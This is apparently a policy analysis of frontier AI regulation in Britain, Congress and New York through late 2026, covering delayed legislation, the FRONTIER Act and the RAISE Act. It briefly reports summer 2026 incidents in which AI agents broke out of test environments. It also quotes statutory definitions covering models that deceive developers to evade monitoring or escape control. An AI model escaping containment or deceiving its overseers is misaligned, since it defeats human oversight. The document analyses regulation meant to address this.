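| **Safety evidence before release** | Tests before many launches, which a company can skip or overrule |
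| **Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses** | Disclosure when a company chooses |
| **Power to restrict or halt a model** | Nothing |
| **Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse** | Tests of some downloadable models, often after release |
| **Liability and redress** | Nothing |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Nothing |

Voluntary cooperation therefore helps a fair amount with access, verification and evidence before release, but very little with the other seven areas. Even in those three, it depends on the company. AISI's independent tests of GPT-6 Astra contradicted OpenAI's account of the model, but OpenAI didn't have to respond before launching it.

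Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model meets them, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). If contracts and financial pressures discourage staff from raising concerns, as former employees said they do, voluntary disclosure is least reliable when a company has the most to hide.

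### What the new regulator could do

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator that could require developers of high-risk systems to have their safety claims independently verified. Evaluators would get meaningful access to those systems, and a large change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The regulator could also pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already on the market if nobody could control its risks.

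The powers over training and testing address a weakness in a law that covers only releases. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents did the damage during development and testing, before the models involved went on sale to the public, so a regulator that waited for the release would have acted too late.

But those powers would also be the hardest to use against companies that train their models in the United States, because the regulator could only threaten to keep the finished model out of Britain. Powers over release and suspension are more practical because they apply to something a company wants to do in Britain. They work badly against open-weight models, though, because anyone who has downloaded one could keep their copy after the regulator ordered the developer to stop distributing it.

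The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes a single regulator, along with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Some of this could wait. A short bill on access, incident reporting and the power to halt a release would fulfil most of what Labour promised in 2024, and Parliament could pass it much sooner than the law on the whole AI supply chain that the human rights committee wants.

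Even a quick acceptance would not produce a law soon. By convention, ministers have until about mid-January 2027 to reply. The current session began in May 2026, so the next will probably begin in spring or summer 2027. If the bill then took most of a year to pass, it would become law in 2028, almost four years after the King's Speech.

### Ministers' own reasons

Ministers have given two main reasons for waiting. One is that rules should apply where people use AI. In a second written answer, on 23 February 2026, Narayan (2026) said this was right for the "vast majority" of systems. A minister in the House of Lords made the same case in July and said the government would "legislate where we need to" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is sensible for a hospital's scheduling software, whose risks depend on how the hospital uses it, but it doesn't answer the case for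 regulating frontier developers. A model's ability to hack is a risk wherever people use it, and Labour's pledge concerned only a handful of companies.

The other reason is the pacing problem. Narayan told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming, according to a UK Parliament transcript. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but most of the ten gaps call for duties that would go out of date slowly, such as incident reporting. Ministers have also legislated on other fast-moving uses of AI. Narayan cited new powers to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content when an MP asked him in May how he would move beyond voluntary agreements (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)).

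Narayan defended the existing approach after the summer's incidents by telling Parliament that standard security measures and full monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. If he is right, some of the best-funded AI companies in the world failed to take known precautions, which is a fairly good argument for making those precautions compulsory.

In October, Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. His point was that expertise matters as much as legislation. But the act that created those inspectors also let them enter a mill without the owner's consent, a power AISI lacks even though it has far more experts.

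These stated reasons don't explain why Labour changed its mind, though ministers may well believe them. AI was already moving fast in 2024, and the party knew about point-of-use regulation because the Conservatives had adopted it. Ministers never published the trigger for legislation that MPs had asked for, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they were waiting for something in particular. As late as 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also said he had not written to his cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week. That is a narrow denial, but a bill needs the cabinet's agreement, and his letter gives no sign that he had begun to seek it.

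### Washington and copyright

The American government changed between the pledge and the first postponements. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly for fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In the same month, Kyle took "safety" out of AISI's name, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though British officials denied that they were following Washington.

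This is the best-supported explanation for the delay in early 2025, though it rests on unnamed sources and timing. It works less well for 2026. In July Byrne quoted a Financial Times report that Burnham's team worried about depending on an American model of "unfettered tech boosterism", and added that Washington had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. A government with those worries had a reason to want its own legal right of access, but it didn't propose one.

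The copyright dispute probably delayed the bill more. Ministers had proposed to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers were furious. Their allies in the House of Lords repeatedly amended a separate data bill to make AI companies disclose what they had used, holding it up for weeks in the spring of 2025. In June The Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped his short safety bill in favour of a larger one that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

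Combining the two subjects made some sense, because peers would have tried to add copyright clauses to any AI bill. But a fairly popular proposal to test dangerous models then had to wait for the government to settle an argument between two powerful industries. Kendall (2026), Kyle's successor as technology secretary, published the government's report on copyright in March. By July a minister had admitted to the Lords that neither the creative industries nor the technology companies supported the original plan. The copyright dispute explains the delay from mid-2025 to the spring of 2026 quite well, but it doesn't explain why ministers didn't then go back to the short bill.

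Lack of parliamentary time is a poor excuse. Ministers found time in May 2026 for 37 bills, including one to let English authorities tax overnight visitors and a draft bill against ticket touts. They may have had good reasons to put those first, but they chose to do so. AI was also "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

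### Investment, memoranda and lobbying

The government badly wanted AI companies to invest. In July 2026 Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry that the AI Growth Zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private money and almost no public money. He said one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain. Kyle (2025) told financiers in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025* that Britain was "not burdened by over-regulation" and that he had spent "ages" before the election asking businesses what they needed.

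A minister who promotes the country this way has a motive to avoid a law that investors might dislike. But a narrow law might not deter much investment. If it required companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, they could not avoid this by building their data centres in another country, such as France. Companies might still see the law as a sign of stricter rules to come.

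The government also signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers while the bill was stalled. Anthropic signed the first on 14 February 2025, the day AISI changed its name. It dealt mainly with using the company's Claude models in public services. OpenAI signed one in July 2025 covering possible investment in data centres, wider government use of its models and more sharing of information with AISI. In December, Google DeepMind signed one promising British scientists early access to its research tools and more joint work on safety.

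None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and none prevents Parliament from regulating the company that signed it. They may have helped AISI by keeping the companies friendly. But the technology department was negotiating for favours from the same companies it was supposed to be drafting a law to regulate. Being their promoter and customer as well as their future rule-maker made it easy for the department to put the law off.

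Lobbying records are too thin to show what the companies said about the bill. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with only a few words about the subject. These lists show that Kyle dined with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the spring of 2025, a few months before the two signed OpenAI's memorandum, but not whether they discussed the bill. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who work for clients, so a company's own policy staff needn't appear on it. Burnham's office announced that he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the weekend before his November warning, and said what he had asked them but not how they had answered.

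People have also moved from government to AI companies. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, and said he would give the money to charity. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak and later advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026. He meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She is right about ARIA, but the appointments are a weak explanation for the missing law, because both men took their jobs after the bill had first slipped. The appointments do give Anthropic people who know how ministers make these decisions.

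In February 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI policy, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The absence of the promised law meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Labour's pledge is a reasonable statement of the public interest, since the party campaigned on it and won. Policy then moved away from the pledge in a direction that suited the companies. Critics still lack evidence that the companies set out to stop the bill and succeeded.

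By autumn 2026 some companies were publicly asking for rules. In September OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements on the largest developers. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* pointed out that rich companies can bear such rules more easily than poor ones. In November Anthropic's Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside audits, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Neither proposal was specifically for Britain, and a company that publicly supports a law can still fight its clauses in private. But the proposals make it harder to blame these two companies for the government's continued silence after September.

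Corrosive capture is therefore plausible for 2025 but unproven. The complaint about slowness is better supported. Almost three years after a British government said that voluntary measures would probably not match the risk, companies still had no legal duty to submit a model for testing, and ministers had not even published a draft bill. The draft due in 2024, along with any comments the companies made on it, would be much better evidence than a list of dinners of whether they helped stop it.

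## Congress and the attempt to override state AI laws

Like Parliament, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but several American states have written their own. Many AI companies and their trade groups would prefer a single national rule, which would require a federal law that preempts the state ones. Since 2025 their allies in Washington have pursued this goal through a budget bill, an executive order and a bipartisan bill whose terms keep changing.

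### Ten years without state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. Two months later, House Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. They chose the budget bill because the Senate could pass it through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so senators rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money.

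The industry was divided over the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans in Congress also fought it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had helped negotiate it, withdrew her support.

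On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. But it shows that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them.

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to that year's defence bill but failed, and Trump then acted without Congress.

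### Pressure from the White House

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband programme money left over after they had paid for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested both moves. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

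Butler is right about the order itself. The task force can only ask a judge to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Congress has passed few statutes on AI. The FTC tried to establish such a conflict on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind the courts, so the commission's theory will matter only if a judge accepts it.

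The White House had more success with a letter to the Utah Senate's majority leader. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who used to work at Google, had proposed a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In its letter of 12 February 2026, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably contributed, though the legislature might have dropped the bill anyway. The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

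On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it light on protection. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said it showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. The framework had no legal force, but it made the industry's main request the president's official position.

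### Colorado retreats and Connecticut doesn't

Companies complained about Colorado's AI Act of 2024 more than any other state law. It dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with frontier models. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over it, as did the Justice Department. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

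This is the closest the campaign has come to overturning a state law, but the lawsuits only partly explain it. Polis, a Democrat, had signed the original act with reservations and called for a national approach. Colorado's legislators had postponed the act's start date in the summer of 2025, months before Trump's order. The lawsuits and the threat to broadband money may have helped a governor and an industry that already wanted changes. Since no judge ruled on the act, other states still don't know whether the federal arguments would succeed in court.

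In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, signed a broad AI bill that CCIA had opposed at a hearing in March and had asked him to veto in May, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

### A trade instead of a ban

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban, state laws on how companies build AI models, but not state laws on how people use AI. In exchange, it would have required frontier developers to prepare risk plans before releasing their models and given whistleblowers protection.

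The draft would also have established CAISI in law. Officials had set up the centre without legislation, and a statute would have prevented a later administration from abolishing it alone. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft borrowed text from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the commerce secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American systems and those of competitors. But the draft's testing programme was voluntary, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so CAISI would have had no right to demand a model.

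Few groups were satisfied with the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it to get other state laws struck down in court. Their fear was reasonable, because a company facing a state penalty could argue that a rule about how customers use AI was really a rule about how developers build it.

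Obernolte and Trahan then split the package. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven smaller bills carrying most of the draft got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said, "It is a frustratingly slow process." He and Trahan put the rules for frontier developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

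### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It divides these developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower ones.

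| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly outside audit; register; report regularly on risks from using its own models internally |
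| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

A critical safety incident could be the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

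The yearly auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be generous, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could cite those benefits to justify a large chance of disaster.

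Each company would also choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. To discourage this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. But it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, which weakens their incentive to be careful.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill. It argued that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the technology changed. It also asked for more government powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. One of the bill's central mechanisms is a non-profit's proposal, so industry was not the only outside group to influence it.

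If a catastrophe looked imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies some protection from improvised restrictions like those on Anthropic's models in mid-2026, if officials justified them by citing such a risk.

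The bill never mentions CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the verifiers. CAISI could advise this official, but its tests would stay voluntary. The Commons business committee wants a similar arrangement for Britain, with a regulator separate from the testers. The bill doesn't say how the American regulator would get the testers' evidence.

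The law could also go out of date because the under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. This restriction on the under secretary suits the companies, although nobody has shown that they asked for it.

The bill's tiers are poor evidence that it would keep new companies out of the market. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill was aimed at a handful of companies and would leave start-ups alone. The text supports his claim, since only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI would need a licensed verifier.

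### What states could no longer do

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it targets. States could still enforce general laws on consumer protection and civil rights, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

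The July text is narrower than the June draft, but its ban would last until Congress repealed it. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia attacked what he took to be a three-year ban in the bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit was in the June draft, and his objection is stronger against the indefinite ban in the July text.

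The ban also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a company trained a small model on virus genomes, the federal law would not require it to report an accident involving a dangerous pathogen, and section 9(b) would apparently stop states from requiring a report. The sponsors may not have intended this, and they could fix it by using the same definition in both places.

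On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override state laws only where they protect the public less than the federal law does. A state law with two clauses shows the difference. The first requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, and the second requires large developers to get an outside audit every two years.

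| State clause | Federal rule | July text | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report incidents within 24 hours** | 72 hours | The state clause is void, and companies have 72 hours | The state clause survives, and companies must report within 24 hours |
| **Audit every two years** | Every year | The state clause is void, and companies need a yearly audit | The state clause gives way, and companies need a yearly audit |

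The July text would give a company one deadline for the whole country. The November outline would require it to follow the strictest state where it does business, so the federal law would mainly help people in states with weak rules or none. Some state laws would be hard to compare with the federal one. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours but only when somebody had been hurt, which is faster than the federal rule but covers fewer incidents. A judge would probably have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

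### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

CCIA's economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output over the decade. That is a lot of growth to expect from preempting state laws, many of which have not yet passed.

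The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, because it is based on Congress overriding state AI laws in general, while section 9(b) covers three narrow subjects. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those 131 laws would burden a company subject to all of them, but laws on different subjects often apply to different companies.

Schruers made a better argument at the December panel. Some states require websites to verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Such conflicts are expensive, and they hurt small companies without large legal departments most. But the FRONTIER Act would leave laws protecting children in place, so it would do little about his own example. Schruers said preemption was not an end in itself and that what mattered was whether the country had a consistent national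 approach.

Butler also thinks a national law could provide consistency. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and the courts could then settle any direct conflicts under existing law. If the federal law were as strong as he wants, the public would lose little at first from preempting the states. The main advantage of a federal floor over a ban on state laws is that states could still respond if a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to act.

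Fiefia argues that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division is close to the FRONTIER Act's, and it would make most of what his own Utah bill covers a federal responsibility. He can reasonably support both the division and the bill as long as the federal government is doing nothing about catastrophic risks.

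### Where the bill stood in December

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December on a package combining the pieces. At the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. He had not agreed to her changes, which also include wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. Bills lapse if they don't pass by the end of a Congress, so unless both chambers act very quickly, the sponsors will have to reintroduce any version after 3 January 2027.

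The year-end defence bill was the other possible route, but Lau and colleagues mention no preemption clause in their account of the talks over its chip provisions. Although leaders can add text to such a bill at the last minute, a preemption clause had failed a year earlier and had even less chance after the Democrats' victory.

Nobody on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass one within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

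### Influence without a statute

The companies and their trade groups clearly set the agenda. Congress spent a year and a half debating how far to restrict the states, and even supporters of strict rules had to start from that question. The companies had more influence over the executive. Five months after the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws, Trump pursued much of the same goal by executive order. Corrosive capture is plausible here, but Trump and his advisers also believed that state laws would help China catch up, and would probably have opposed many of them without lobbying.

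The industry did much worse in Congress. In 2025 its allies sought a ten-year ban on state AI laws and offered the states' supporters nothing in return. By July 2026 a much narrower ban came with concessions that included incident reports, audits and an emergency power to stop a model, and in November Trahan proposed giving up most of the ban as well. The terms have moved away from what the industry wanted, which is the opposite of what a captured Congress would produce. Lobbyists may still have weakened individual clauses, such as the one-way thresholds, but showing that would require earlier drafts or correspondence.

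Congress was slow. In September, 14 months after the Senate vote, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." He thought disclosure and outside auditing could move quickly because both the large developers and safety advocates supported them. If he is right, the dispute over preemption is holding up rules that most participants support.

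But the delay has done less damage than Britain's because the states could act in the meantime. The state laws also give the companies a reason to accept federal duties, since they dislike those laws and will remain subject to them while Congress is deadlocked. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah proposal in the coming session, this time as a member of the chamber where it failed.

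## New York's RAISE Act and the election money around it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one of the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to override. It also became a Washington dispute when its sponsor, state assembly member Alex Bores, ran for Congress in 2026. Part of the AI industry funded a campaign to defeat him, and another part helped fund a much larger one to elect him. The act is better documented than most AI policy, because anyone can compare the bill that legislators passed with the law that replaced it.

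### From the June bill to the final law

Bores and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, got the bill through both chambers in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The table compares the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the final text, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

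| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, plus models above $5 million that developers train on a larger model's output | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| **Companies with the main duties** | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
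| **Dangerous models** | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but companies must publish and follow a safety framework |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt | Within 72 hours, but in most cases only after death or injury |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
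| **Starting date** | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The final law narrowed companies' duty to report the theft of a model's weights. Under the June bill, a company had 72 hours to tell the state about a theft that showed an increased risk of mass casualties. Under the final law, it must report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, when a warning would be much less useful. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news organisation that investigated the lobbying, concluded that companies would mostly be documenting disasters after the event. That is broadly right, but a company must still report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if the model has done no harm.

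The revenue test reduces the obligations of some companies with dangerous models. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a start-up that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million. Under the final law, that start-up must publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. The test favors new entrants, which suits venture capitalists, whose AI companies often raise billions before they earn much. Venture capitalists were among the bill's most determined opponents.

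The final law is stronger than the June bill in some respects. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the June bill. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, and it requires large developers to send that office regular summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions the rewrite removed, but the June bill contained neither.

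The replacement law's later starting date may have mattered as much as its wording. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement, so the stricter law may briefly have been in force. New York had no reporting duty in effect that summer, when AI agents broke out of several test environments.

### Who asked for the changes

At first the industry wanted no law at all. Trade groups asked Hochul for a veto within days of the bill's passage, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). The technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress said the bill would stifle innovation, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported. Alphabet and Meta focused their state lobbying spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg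 Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, sent New Yorkers text messages opposing the bill.

In September 2025, California's governor signed a weaker law on the same subject, which gave the industry a more modest request to make. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that a representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had said the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. On 9 December, Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that replaced their whole bill with California's text, almost word for word. She reportedly threatened a veto if they refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

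The sponsors won some of it back in ten days of negotiation. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and the duty to report an incident a company reasonably believes has happened. They also got the new office, but failed to restore the ban on releasing unsafe models or the test based on computing costs. On the day Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California a positive step.

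As far as is known, the companies asked for California's approach as a whole. No published letter ties the lower fines or the revenue test to a particular company. Hochul's draft went further than the lobby group Tech:NYC wanted. Sources told Lapowsky, for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the group preferred some of the original bill's wording to California's. Either other companies had asked for more, or the governor's office had its own reasons.

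Hochul's stated reason, in the memorandum she issued with her signature, was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which a company would have had to interpret before every release, but it doesn't explain why fines should fall by 90 percent. Demanding changes after a bill has passed is normal in New York. MultiState (2025) estimates that Hochul does it to about one bill in seven, though replacing nearly the whole text is much less common. She may also have wanted a law that Washington would find harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state rules, since Trump signed his order against state AI laws two days after she sent her draft.

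Donations to Hochul explain less about her draft than they seem to. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, held fundraisers for her that autumn, but Bores also co-hosted one that raised about $250,000. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations don't affect her decisions. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had frightened her. The group's first advertisement against Bores came out the same week as her draft, too late to have prompted it, but the group had already announced its campaign against him in November.

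Even so, the evidence of corrosive capture is stronger here than for Britain's missing bill or Trump's testing order. The legislature had passed a specific text, and 73 of the 79 letters it received supported the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. The industry then campaigned against the bill and asked for a known alternative, which the governor adopted. Gounardes said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. The evidence doesn't show what Hochul would have done without that pressure. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, the capture would also be weak, because the final law still sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gives New York a regulator that can tighten the rules.

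### California's two attempts

The text that Hochul borrowed had a similar history. In 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it and said the subject belonged to Congress. Anthropic cautiously supported it after getting several of the amendments it asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he worried it was too broad and would stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

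Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. San Francisco Public Press found that in the last weeks before the bill passed, legislators cut its fines, narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, relaxed its reporting duties and removed outside audits. Industry lobbyists had objected to early versions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

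Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. A company may lobby to improve or save a bill it likes, so the spending isn't evidence of bad faith. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell which clauses Anthropic wanted changed. Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for his correspondence with the industry, which California law lets legislators keep secret.

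The companies therefore gained twice from the changes to California's bill. Legislators weakened it after the companies objected, and Hochul then used the result to replace a stronger bill in New York. But the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, not California's. If Congress passes the act, the clause that Bores and Gounardes saved in December 2025 could become the national rule.

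### The Manhattan primary

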